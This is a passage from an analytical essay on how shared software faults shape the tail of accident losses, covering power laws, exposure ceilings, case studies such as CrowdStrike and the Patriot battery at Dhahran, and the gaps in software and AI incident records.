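exposure ceiling = number of units × greatest harm per unit

In the fully shared fleet, the chance of losing more than a given amount is 1 in 1,000 for any amount below $1 million and zero for $1 million or more. Under a power law, that chance would fall by the same factor with each tenfold rise in the loss, so no tail exponent describes this fleet. Correlation on its own makes large losses more likely but doesn't produce a power law.

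The most harm a simultaneous failure could do varies enormously between fleets. If all eleven Therac-25 machines had failed at the same moment, they could have overdosed eleven patients. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached less than 1% of Windows computers, so a fault that crashed every Windows computer would affect more than 100 times as many. At the CrowdStrike outage's cost of about $600 per computer, the loss would exceed $500 billion. This rough estimate is probably too low, because the $600 covers only the losses of the largest American companies, and repairs would take longer if every organisation needed technicians in the same week.

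A power law can arise if the fleets themselves differ enough in size. Suppose that faults strike software products at random and that each fault disables the product's whole fleet, at a cost of h per unit. If the fleet size S has tail exponent a, then

P(loss > x) = P(S > x/h) ≈ C·(x/h)^(−a) = (C·h^a)·x^(−a)

The losses have the same exponent as the fleet sizes, and the harm per unit affects only the constant. If a is 1, fleets ten times as large are a tenth as common, so losses ten times as large are a tenth as likely. This result requires the units to fail together. If they failed one at a time, each accident would cause a loss of h, regardless of fleet size.

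Real units do not all suffer the same harm, but this usually doesn't change the exponent. Robert and Segers, in *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, study the total of a random number of insurance claims. If the number of claims has a heavier tail than the size of each claim, then under fairly mild conditions the far tail of the total is the same as if every claim were average in size, because individual differences mostly cancel out over, say, 100,000 claims. One of their examples is earthquake insurance, where a single earthquake can bring a huge number of claims, each limited by the value of a building. If claim size has the heavier tail instead, the total has the same exponent as claim size.

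The exponent also stays the same if a fault disables only part of each fleet, as long as the affected share does not depend on the fleet's size. If larger fleets are better protected, the exponent changes. For example, if a fleet 100 times as large typically loses only ten times as many units, the exponent of the losses is twice that of the fleet sizes.

The evidence that software fleets have such a distribution is suggestive but indirect. Maillart, Sornette and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical Tests of Zipf's law Mechanism In Open Source Linux Distribution*, studied Debian, a free operating system built from separate pieces of software called packages. They counted how many other packages depend on each one and found that the counts follow Zipf's law, a power law with exponent 1, over four orders of magnitude. The pattern held in four releases between 2002 and 2007, while the number of packages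 tripled. They attribute it to proportional growth, in which packages that many others already use gain new users faster, though chance also plays a large part. *Complex Dependencies in Large Software Systems* (2009) found the same law in Maven, a repository of Java software.

A fault in a widely used package can affect everything that depends on it, but the number of dependent packages is only a proxy for the number of machines affected, because a program that no other package needs may still run on millions of computers. For AI, *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models on the sharing site Hugging Face accounted for 80% of downloads. A heavy tail would produce such concentration, though the figure does not establish an exponent. Any power law in fleet sizes also has an upper limit, because no fleet can contain more computers than exist.

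### When the harm per unit is already heavy-tailed

So far the harm from one unit has been fixed or fairly predictable. Suppose instead that the cost of one machine's failure follows a power law, P(cost > x) ≈ C·x^(−α). If N machines each fail with a small probability p, independently of one another, a very large total almost always comes from one enormous failure, and any of the N machines could be the source:

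P(total > x) ≈ N·p·C·x^(−α)

If all the machines fail together and suffer the same cost, each has to lose only x/N for the total to reach x:

P(total > x) ≈ p·C·(x/N)^(−α) = N^α·p·C·x^(−α)

Both expressions contain x^(−α), so correlation leaves the exponent alone. It multiplies the probability of a very large loss by N^α ÷ N, or N^(α−1). For 1,000 machines this can be a large increase or a decrease:

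| Tail exponent α | Each machine needs only a thousandth of the loss, which multiplies the chance by | There is one chance instead of 1,000, which divides it by | Net effect of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | × 1,000 |
| 1.5 | about 32,000 | 1,000 | × 32 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.7 | 126 | 1,000 | × 0.13 |

When α is below 1, a loss 1,000 times larger is less than 1,000 times rarer. Independent machines then have a heavier far tail than correlated ones, because each is another chance of an enormous loss. *Multivariate extremes and the aggregation of dependent risks* (Embrechts, Lambrigger and Wüthrich, 2008) gives the example of two losses with α = 0.5, each with a 1% chance of exceeding 10,000. Their total has a 1% chance of exceeding 20,000 if the losses are identical, and about 40,000 if they are independent.

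*On the Tail Behavior of Sums of Dependent Risks* (Barbe, Fougères and Genest, 2006) derives the factors N and N^α for the two extremes, and Embrechts and colleagues prove that the factor lies between them for a broad class of partly dependent losses. Their proof requires that no unit's gain can offset another's loss, which is reasonable for accidents. *Bounds for randomly shared risk of heavy-tailed loss factors* (Kley and Klüppelberg, 2015) shows the same reversal at α = 1 when several parties, such as insurers, share the losses at random. *Asymptotic Diversification of Value-at-Risk with Heterogeneous Tails* (Chen, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for one widely used family of models, stronger dependence steadily raises the far tail if α is above 1 and lowers it if α is below 1. Units with lighter tails than the rest have a negligible effect.

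Below α = 1, the reversal extends beyond the far tail. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a standard type of power law, spreading the same exposure over more independent units makes a loss above any given size at least as likely. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) reviews several proofs of this kind. Measured exponents for cyber losses are 0.6 to 0.7, so these results could seem to refute the idea that shared software makes extreme losses more likely.

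They do not, because the harm that one machine can do has a limit. Suppose that each of the 1,000 machines fails with probability 0.001 a year, that α is 0.7, and that a failure costs at least $1,000 but never more than $1 billion:

| Total loss in a year | Machines fail independently | Machines fail together at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| above $100 million | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 25,000 |
| above $10 billion | practically impossible | 1 in 630,000 |

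A single machine can cause a $100 million loss, so 1,000 independent chances of that loss are worse than one shared chance. No machine can cause a $10 billion loss alone. If machines fail independently, a loss that large would require more than ten of them to suffer nearly the worst possible failure in the same year. Correlation therefore makes losses too large for any one unit to cause more likely, even when α is below 1. The CrowdStrike outage was a loss of this kind. The Fukushima disaster was not, because a single nuclear plant was enough to cause it.

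### Failing together with different losses

Machines can also fail together without suffering the same harm. The length of the Microsoft 365 outage affected all customers, so a longer one would have raised most of their losses together. After the CrowdStrike outage, each organisation repaired its own computers, and its loss depended partly on its own staff and backups. In most joint failures, the severities probably fall somewhere between identical and independent.

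If the severities are independent, the effect of correlation is mostly on intermediate losses. Take the same fleet with α = 1.5 and a minimum cost of $1,000. The average failure then costs $3,000, so a joint failure costs around $3 million:

| Total loss in a year | Independent failures | Joint failure, independent severities | Joint failure, same severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| above $2 million | 1 in 89,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
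| above $100 million | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 1 million |

Losses above $2 million are most likely when machines fail together with independent severities, because almost every joint failure costs more than that. Failing together hardly changes the chance of a loss above $100 million, because such a loss has to come from one exceptionally expensive machine failure, and the expected number of machine failures is the same whether or not they happen together.

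Some research on banks appears to show that joint failure matters little. Frachot, Roncalli and Salomon (2004), in *The Correlation Problem in Operational Risk*, considered two classes of loss whose yearly numbers rise and fall in perfect step, while the size of each loss is independent. If the two classes have the same spread of sizes, the correlation between their total losses is

correlation of totals = correlation of numbers ÷ (1 + c²)

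where c is the standard deviation of a loss divided by its mean. When a few losses are much larger than the rest, c is large and the correlation small. Using data from the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, they put it below 4%, although their formula allows about 10% at the smallest spread they report. They concluded that banks which simply add up the capital for each class hold far too much.

This conclusion depends on how the number of losses varies. Frachot and colleagues assume that a bad year brings somewhat more losses than usual, not thousands at once. If the two halves of the 1,000-machine fleet always fail together, either no machines fail or all 1,000 do, and this affects total losses more than differences in the size of individual losses. With the same spread of loss sizes that gave a 10% correlation for the bank, the correlation between the two halves' total losses would be about 98%.

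### Counting faults or counting accidents

Accident records normally list simultaneous failures as one large event. But when units fail months apart, as the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft did, the severity distribution depends on whether the forecaster counts each crash separately or adds up all the crashes from one fault.

Suppose engineers find ten software faults in a fleet of robot buses over ten years. Six cause one crash each before the engineers remove them, three cause four each, and one causes 32. Every crash kills four people.

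| | Counting each crash | Counting each fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in ten years | 50 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 200 | 200 |
| Average deaths per accident | 4 | 20 |
| Median deaths per accident | 4 | 4 |
| Deaths in the worst accident | 4 | 128 |
| Share of all deaths in the worst accident | 2% | 64% |

The buses and the deaths are the same in both columns. Counting crashes gives a distribution with no tail, while counting faults gives one in which a single accident accounts for most of the deaths. Counting faults also makes accidents look five times rarer. A forecaster who multiplies the frequency from one column by the severity from the other will overestimate or underestimate the total deaths by a factor of five.

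Counting harm by fault can produce a power law even if no machines fail simultaneously. The expected harm from one fault is the expected number of accidents before removal (N × r × T) times the average harm per accident. If fleet sizes (N) have a power-law tail and the other quantities do not depend on fleet size, the total harm per fault has the same exponent as the fleet sizes. The exposure ceiling for one joint failure also no longer applies, because a machine may hurt people repeatedly, and each accident adds to the total.

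Insurers decide in their contracts whether to count harms from a shared fault as one event or many. The toy maker Mattel faced lawsuits over infants who were injured or died while using its Rock 'n Play sleeper, allegedly because of a design defect. In *Mattel, Inc. v. XL Insurance America, Inc.* (2025), a Delaware Superior Court judge ruled that all the claims were a single "occurrence" under policies running from 2011 to 2020, which had clauses grouping injuries from the same defect in similar products. But above the lowest layer of insurance, the court assigned claims to the years in which the injuries happened, so the single occurrence could affect several years of insurance.

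Grouping claims can determine whether a loss appears in an insurer's record at all. Venable, the law firm that represented Mattel, gives an example in *Making the Most of Your Product Liability Insurance* (2026) in which the company pays the first $500,000 of each occurrence. If 50 claims settle for $400,000 each, the insurer pays nothing when they count as separate occurrences, but up to $19.5 million, depending on the policy's limit, when they count as one.

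Bank regulators also have to decide when to group losses together. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* (2023) requires banks to have a policy on grouped losses and sets a normal threshold of €20,000 for recording a loss. A software fault that cost €15,000 in each of 1,000 places could therefore be recorded as a €15 million loss or left out of the data, depending on the grouping. If a bank enters losses from related events in its accounts over several years, the rules assign each part to the year in which it was entered. Even a nearly simultaneous failure can raise doubts about what counts as one event. In *Responding to the CrowdStrike Outage*, the insurance broker Aon expected the outage to test the event definitions in specialised reinsurance and bonds.

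Counting accidents suits emergency planners, who need to know how bad one day could be, while counting faults suits a manufacturer or its insurer. A comparison between software and industrial plants must use the same method for both, because plants can share faults too, such as a flawed reactor design or a company's neglect of ventilation in all its mines. A forecaster who groups software accidents by fault but lists plant accidents one by one makes the software tail heavier just by how the accidents are counted.

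### Which versions of the claim hold

| Claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Joint failure makes losses beyond the reach of any single unit more likely | yes, up to the exposure ceiling |
| Correlation by itself lowers the tail exponent | no |
| Joint failures produce a power law | only if fleet sizes or the harm per unit already follow one, and only up to the ceiling |
| Correlation raises the far tail without changing the exponent | yes if α is above 1 and severities are shared; hardly at all if severities are independent; the reverse if α is below 1, for losses that one unit could cause alone |
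| One fault does more extreme harm than one accident | yes if some faults cause many accidents, but this depends on counting by fault |

The thesis that software is more prone to extreme losses than separate plants needs only the claim about losses larger than any single unit could cause, and that claim does not depend on a power law. To apply the thesis to a particular fleet, a forecaster must estimate how likely a shared failure is, how many units it could reach, and how much harm each unit could do. A power-law exponent fitted to past accidents provides none of these estimates.

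## Why software accidents kill few people but cost a great deal

How much harm one failing unit can do depends on whether a forecaster counts deaths or money. In the best-known software accidents, the two counts differ enormously:

| Accident | Systems affected | Deaths | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | 11 radiotherapy machines | 3 | no figure |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | one missile battery, though others had the same fault | 28 | no figure |
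| Ariane 5, 1996 | 2 guidance units on one rocket | 0 | about $370 million |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 8 servers | 0 | over $460 million |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 387 airliners | 346 | over $18 billion, by Boeing's estimate in early 2020 |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | about 8.5 million computers | none confirmed | $5.4 billion, largest American companies only |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | most of the gateway servers, with users worldwide | none reported | no settled figure |

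All 377 deaths in the table involved radiotherapy machines, airliners or a missile battery. Nobody has confirmed a death from the failures that affected millions of people. The gas leak at Bhopal killed ten times as many people as these seven accidents combined.

The 737 MAX accidents were the deadliest of the seven and also the most expensive. All the deaths occurred in the crashes of two aircraft, but regulators grounded every 737 MAX. Boeing's cost estimate consists almost entirely of the resulting compensation to airlines and extra production costs.

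### Why few people die

Software can hurt people only through equipment it controls, through information they rely on, or by failing to stop an existing danger, because it stores no poison, pressure or explosives itself. The plant at Bhopal, by contrast, held tonnes of toxic chemicals, so a leak could kill thousands of people whatever its computers did.

The most widely copied programs control nothing dangerous. The same e-mail program can run on a hundred million computers because each extra copy costs almost nothing, while airliner software has only as many copies as there are airliners. Even so, if all 387 MAX aircraft had crashed with as many people aboard as the Lion Air flight, about 73,000 people would have died. The actual toll was far lower because the fault affected an aircraft only when that aircraft's own sensor gave a false reading.

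Many software failures stop a service, which is dangerous in an aircraft but usually only a nuisance in an office. During the Microsoft 365 outage, people mostly waited or found another way to work. *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage...* (Sharma, 2026) reports that some Japanese government staff switched to paper and text messages, a court in Manchester sent juries home early, and New Zealand stopped processing visa applications. Staff taking emergency calls in Britain could not pass on patients' details in the usual way, and a large backlog built up.

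Where software does control something dangerous, engineers often add a physical barrier, like the circuits that kept the Therac-20's beam off when its program went wrong. The barrier does not run the program, so it does not share the program's faults.

### Why the money adds up

Almost everyone who loses a service loses a little time or business, and these small losses add up:

total loss ≈ users affected × hours without the service × loss per user per hour

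In October 2021 a mistaken maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres for six hours. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) reports that billions of people lost access. If each hour without Facebook cost two billion people one cent each, the six hours would have cost $120 million in total. Such estimates are often too high, because people do some of the missed work and buy some of the goods later.

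Deaths do not add up this way, because an outage kills someone only if that person urgently needs the service and has no substitute. Suppose 10 million people lose a service for five hours, at a cost of $10 an hour each. The loss is $500 million. If one user-hour in a million includes an emergency that depends on the service, there are 50 emergencies. If people find another way to get help in 49 of them, one person dies.

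Forscey and colleagues conclude that even the largest cyber incidents had contained consequences, and that none came close to the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. The incidents they list include NotPetya, a malicious program that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017. They still expect a national or global cyber catastrophe eventually, but consider current models too crude for confident conclusions.

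### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

A rounding error contributed to 28 deaths on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. A Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American army barracks. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

The computer stored the time since it was last switched on as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part. Its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, so the conversion lost some precision. The error grew by about 0.0034 seconds for every hour the system ran.

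That matters when the target flies at about five times the speed of sound. The radar looked for the missile only within a calculated area called the range gate, and the error moved this area by about 7 metres an hour. After 20 hours it was 137 metres off, far enough for the missile to fall outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its range gate was about 687 metres off.

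The designers had expected Patriot batteries to run for only a few hours in one place. Two weeks before the attack, the Army learned from Israeli data that batteries were running for longer and that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials thought such long runs were unusual, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

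Dhahran shows that a program can contribute to many deaths without controlling the weapon that causes them. The fault stopped a Patriot battery from tracking an incoming Scud. A working battery might still have missed, since experts dispute how many Scuds the Patriot stopped in that war. But the same fault would have left any battery that had run for more than about 20 hours without a restart unable to track a Scud, so a larger attack could have got past several batteries at once.

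### False warnings of nuclear attack

A false warning of nuclear attack could lead to more deaths than any other failure discussed here. In November 1979, American warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet attack. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, attributes the alarm to data from a training tape that entered the system during a momentary circuit failure at a ground station. The United States began preparing to retaliate. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false American warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles.

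The warning systems could not launch weapons themselves, and people had several minutes to check the warnings. In 1979 and 1980, American officers compared them with separate satellite and radar data, which showed no attack. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had less evidence, and he judged the warning false partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles.

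People are a weaker safeguard when a computer display is their main source of information. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. *Machine Failing* counts this among the accidents to which software contributed, and blames a development process that gave the users of military systems little say until late in the design.

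The three false alarms don't show that the safeguards are reliable. If each alarm had a one-in-five chance of starting a nuclear war, all three would still have ended harmlessly about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The surviving record also over-represents alarms that people caught, because nobody could have written a normal accident report about one that ended in a full-scale war.

### Emergency calls and a hotel pool

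On 18 September 2025 a firewall upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls over about 13 hours. Early reports linked three or four deaths to the outage, although it is hard to know whether an ambulance would have saved them. Ordinary calls still worked, and according to the company's chief executive, no alarm alerted staff to the blocked emergency calls.

Most phone network traffic is not urgent, so an outage can affect a great many customers but endanger only a few. But those few may not have time to find another phone. A backup that is good enough for ordinary use may therefore be too slow in an emergency.

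Even office e-mail can become part of a safety system. On 13 November 2026, during the Microsoft 365 outage, an automatic dosing system put too much chlorine into the pool of a hotel at Phantasialand, a theme park near Cologne. The monitoring equipment sent warnings by e-mail, but staff never received them. Sharma reports that nobody knew of the problem until guests had trouble breathing. Emergency crews assessed 15 people and took four to hospital.

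The park's operator blames the missing warnings on the Microsoft outage, and it has an interest in doing so. Its explanation is plausible, since the e-mail service was down at the time, but the outage did not cause the dosing fault. A cybersecurity specialist quoted in EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026) suggested an audible alarm as another way to alert staff, and one beside the pool would have worked without Microsoft.

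A dangerous fault will rarely coincide with an e-mail outage at any one site, but across many sites some coincidences are almost certain. If 100,000 sites rely on e-mailed alarms and each has a dangerous fault once every ten years, about 27 of them will have one during a 24-hour outage. These faults would probably cause separate small accidents rather than one disaster, and investigators might never connect them.

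### Hospitals without their computers

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether losing computers kills people. On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, the American Hospital Association (2024) said that some hospitals had little or no trouble, while others had to delay or cancel procedures or send patients elsewhere. Some local emergency call centres were also down. Affected hospitals used their plans for working without computers. Digital Health Insights puts the outage's cost to the health care industry at close to $2 billion.

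Researchers at the University of California San Diego later looked for hospital services that had stopped responding over the internet. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, about a third. Staff use some of the disrupted services directly in treating patients. The study did not measure patients' health, so it cannot show whether anyone died. The absence of confirmed deaths is weak evidence that there were none, because a few extra deaths among thousands of seriously ill patients would be hard to notice.

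Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment to unlock them, allow a better test. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. An earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describes the data, which cover 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

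At each attacked hospital, the researchers measured the difference in death rates between patients before and during the attack. Some of this difference would exist even without an attack, because patients who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home. To estimate the effect of the attack, they subtracted the same difference at similar hospitals that had not been attacked, in the same state but outside the local area.

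| Comparison hospitals | Average death rate in hospital | Increase from the attack | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals without an attack | 3.74% | 1.27 percentage points | 34% |
| Hospitals attacked at least five weeks later | 3.64% | 1.40 percentage points | 38% |

The first estimate means about one extra death for every 80 Medicare patients who were in hospital when an attack began. It is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points. When Neprash and colleagues left out two large attacks that each hit several hospitals, the estimate was similar, at 1.15 points, but less certain. In the working paper, mortality rose more during attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, as one would expect if the disruption caused the deaths.

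However, the working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of the patients who died during an attack might have died within weeks anyway. Total deaths were also few. SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate from the working-paper stage that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years, less than one per attack on average.

Ransomware attacks are deliberate, so their frequency is not evidence of how often accidents happen. The deaths they cause are still relevant to the severity of accidents, because a doctor who cannot open a patient's scan has the same problem whether a criminal or a faulty update disabled the computer. The timing of an attack is also unlikely to depend on how ill the patients are that week, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

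An accidental outage could be less deadly than ransomware because it is usually shorter. Attacked hospitals took up to three weeks to return to their normal number of patients, whereas many computers hit by the CrowdStrike outage were working again within a day. But a fleet-wide outage could be deadlier. When one hospital was attacked, its neighbours took in most of the patients it could not treat, and researchers detected no rise in deaths at the neighbouring hospitals. If the same fault disabled the neighbours too, those patients would have nowhere nearby to go.

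Suppose an accident disrupted a third of American hospitals as badly as a ransomware attack, with 100,000 Medicare patients in their beds. A rise of 1.27 percentage points in in-hospital mortality would mean about 1,270 more deaths among them. This rough calculation assumes the effect would be the same on a national scale, but it shows how a software fault could contribute to over a thousand deaths without an explosion or a crash, and why no single death would look like a software accident.

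### When a software fault could kill many people

A software fault is most likely to kill people when the software controls something dangerous or protects people from it, no fallback works, and nobody has time to intervene. The death toll can be very high only if a single unit can kill many people or many units fail together.

| Accident | Danger involved | Working fallback | Time to intervene | Units failing at the same moment |
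|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 overdoses | radiation beam | none | almost none | one |
| 737 MAX crashes | aircraft in flight | cutting power to the control, but neither crew saved the aircraft | minutes | one |
| Patriot at Dhahran | incoming missile | none | almost none once the missile was in flight | one known |
| False nuclear warnings | nuclear weapons | other sensors and human judgment | minutes | one warning system |
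| Optus outage | medical emergencies | another phone, if the caller could find one | minutes | hundreds of calls over 13 hours |
| CrowdStrike in hospitals | interrupted treatment | paper records and other hospitals | usually hours | hundreds of hospitals |

In the Therac-25 overdoses, the two MAX crashes and the failure at Dhahran, people were in physical danger, with no effective fallback and too little time to respond. Each of these accidents involved one unit, so the harm was limited to what a single machine, aircraft or missile could cause. In the CrowdStrike and Microsoft 365 outages, huge numbers of systems failed together, but most users were in no physical danger and had time to find another way to work. The Optus outage came closest to combining a widespread failure with all three dangerous conditions, because one fault blocked hundreds of emergency calls and some callers had only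 minutes to get help.

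## What the records of software accidents can and cannot show

To estimate how often a software accident will kill a hundred people or cost a billion dollars, a forecaster needs a list of past accidents that is complete above some known size and records the harm from each in the same unit. The list should also give causes, so the forecaster can group accidents from the same fault, and the number of systems in use, so the forecaster can calculate accident rates.

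Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, points out that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, records every fatal road accident, about 40,000 a year, along with data on how particular vehicle models fare in crashes. Jackson found no government agency with the job of investigating software failures, or even of recording the deaths they contributed to.

### Counting deaths

The best-known attempt to fill this gap is Donald MacKenzie's *Computer-related accidental death* (1994). MacKenzie, a sociologist, collected cases up to the end of 1992, mainly from an online forum called the RISKS Digest, and counted about 1,100 deaths worldwide. He attributed about 3% of them, or 30 deaths, to software errors, about 4% to physical faults, and more than 90% to problems in how people and computers worked together, such as confusing displays.

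The 3% figure depends almost entirely on one event, because 28 of the 30 deaths occurred when the Patriot battery at Dhahran failed. Blaming those deaths on leaving the battery running too long would reduce software's share to about 0.2%. MacKenzie put the 290 people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in the human–computer category, and moving them to software would raise its share from 3% to about 29%. MacKenzie called the data insufficient and noted that a design fault alone rarely causes a death.

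Readers of the RISKS Digest send in whatever they find interesting, and its index, SRI's *Illustrative Risks to the Public*, has headings for election problems, identity theft, chess and April Fools' spoofs. The Digest is useful for learning how computers can fail, but it was never meant to be a statistical sample, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how often failures happen.

American medical-device records are official and much larger. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the FDA's MAUDE database recorded almost 30,000 deaths and 600,000 injuries from device failures between 1985 and 2005. Nobody knows how many involved software. Software's share of device recalls, about 8%, is a poor basis for an estimate, which would come to some 2,300 deaths, because a recall can concern a defect that has hurt nobody. Many failures also go unreported.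 The Council cites a government study of over 1,000 device failures, of which only 1% were reported to the FDA, while Jackson suggests that perhaps 1 in 40 failures is reported.

Recall records are more useful for showing how many units one fault can reach. Between 1990 and 2000, software problems led to recalls of over 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, 41% of all such devices recalled. Vehicle recall notices also give the number of cars that may have a defect. But these records don't show how much harm a fault would have done if nobody had found it.

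### AI incident databases and reporting laws

The main public records of AI accidents are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes all three as voluntary and crowdsourced. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and the databases filter and publish them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, so the companies that have the logs and user numbers contribute little. The entries often lack the information needed to learn from an accident, let alone compare its severity with that of others.

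Compulsory reporting could eventually produce better records. Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only four jurisdictions had reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, South Korea, the European Union and California. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to national regulators, but it had not yet taken effect when they wrote. A separate article, in force since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission.

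California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Both laws cover only incidents above a threshold of seriousness, which is acceptable for studying the most severe incidents as long as the threshold stays the same. Neither law has yet produced a public dataset that a forecaster could use.

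### How the records mislead

The Therac-25, Ariane 5 and 737 MAX accidents are famous because they ended badly. They show what can happen, and investigators documented them unusually well. But an engineer who reads only about accidents in which testing missed a fault cannot tell how often similar testing misses similar faults in products that never hurt anyone.

Many software faults are never recorded as software faults. Students in Chicago blew fuses on a Therac-20 for years before anybody suspected its program. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) quotes an expert who thinks unknown software-related incidents probably far outnumber known ones. Investigators may also blame whoever was at the controls. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for errors they only partly controlled.

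When software does appear in the record, sources disagree about its share of the blame. In 2001, five cancer patients in Panama died after radiation overdoses. A list of fatal accidents compiled by eWeek attributes the doses to "faulty use of software", whereas Jackson blames poorly engineered software. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, killing 159 people, a jury held the maker of the flight-management system 17% responsible. A database could attribute all 159 deaths to software, 17% of them (27), or none. The dispute over the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, raises the same problem. Sources even disagree about how many people the Therac-25 killed. MacKenzie counted two deaths, Leveson and Turner's account supports three if the count includes a patient who was already terminally ill, and the National Research Council gives more than five.

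Lawsuits can uncover documents, as they did for the Therac-25, but settlements can stop further disclosure. One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software. A victim's lawyers tried to question the programmer under oath, but the case settled first. Leveson and Turner never learned what training or experience the programmer had.

Accident records are also hard to interpret without a count of the systems in use. American authorities found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to *Robot Accident Investigation*. Nobody can tell whether robots became safer over that period without knowing how many were working and for how many hours. If deaths doubled while the number of robots tripled, deaths per robot would fall by a third, but a list of deaths would show only the increase.

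Records of harm contain little about near misses, even those that reveal a great deal about how severe accidents could be. On 14 September 2004, controllers at Palmdale, California, lost all voice contact with the aircraft they were directing over a large part of the south-western United States. The National Research Council reports that a countdown timer in the software had reached zero and shut the system down. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the fault and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but staff missed the restart. The backup failed within a minute of starting. Aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, and only their onboard collision-avoidance systems prevented a crash. Because nobody died, a database of deaths would not include the event.

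NASA runs a reporting system for aviation near misses on behalf of the aviation regulator. It can promise anonymity, so pilots can report a mistake without giving evidence to the agency that might punish them. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) asked policymakers to help companies share records of AI near misses as well as accidents.

Press attention distorts the apparent shape of the tail, because journalists are more likely to cover worse accidents. Suppose that severity has tail exponent α, and that the chance of an accident entering the record rises in proportion to x^γ, where x is its severity. Then

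recorded tail exponent = α − γ

If an accident ten times as severe is twice as likely to be recorded, γ is about 0.3. A true exponent of 1.2 would then appear as 0.9, so a distribution with a finite mean would seem to have an infinite one. The formula doesn't apply to accidents so severe that all of them make the news. Recording bias doesn't distort the exponent for those accidents, but there are few of them from which to estimate it.

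### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

Companies keep accounts, but nobody adds up the financial losses of every victim of a large outage. Analysts instead estimate the number of victims, the hours lost and the cost per hour. According to an article in War on the Rocks, cyber catastrophes have no "reliable scorekeeper", whereas two large reinsurers have tracked natural disasters for half a century.

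Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, tried to build such a record. It lists 24 events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected many victims. Its 93 loss estimates come from only 20 sources, many of them popular lists of the "worst viruses" copied from one another. Ten events had only one estimate or several identical ones. Estimates for NotPetya range from $3 billion to $57 billion, and one of them, $8 billion, is a figure Johansmeyer had once given off the cuff at a conference.

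Estimates of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage range from $1 billion to $5.4 billion. Johansmeyer chose $1.7 billion, based on work by the modeling firm Cyence, largely because the $5.4 billion figure, from Parametrix, was inconsistent with estimates of what insurers would pay. The choice is awkward because Parametrix counted only the largest American companies, so Johansmeyer's figure for the whole event is less than a third of Parametrix's estimate for a small part of it.

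A large gap between total and insured losses is normal. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, because big companies bear the first part of a loss and their policies have low limits. Suppose three companies lose $500,000, $5 million and $200 million, and each has a policy that pays for the part of a loss between $1 million and $10 million. The insurers pay them nothing, $4 million and $9 million respectively, or about 6% of the total loss. They would pay the third company the same $9 million whether it lost $10 million or $10 billion, so insurance payments can hide the size of the largest losses, which determine the tail.

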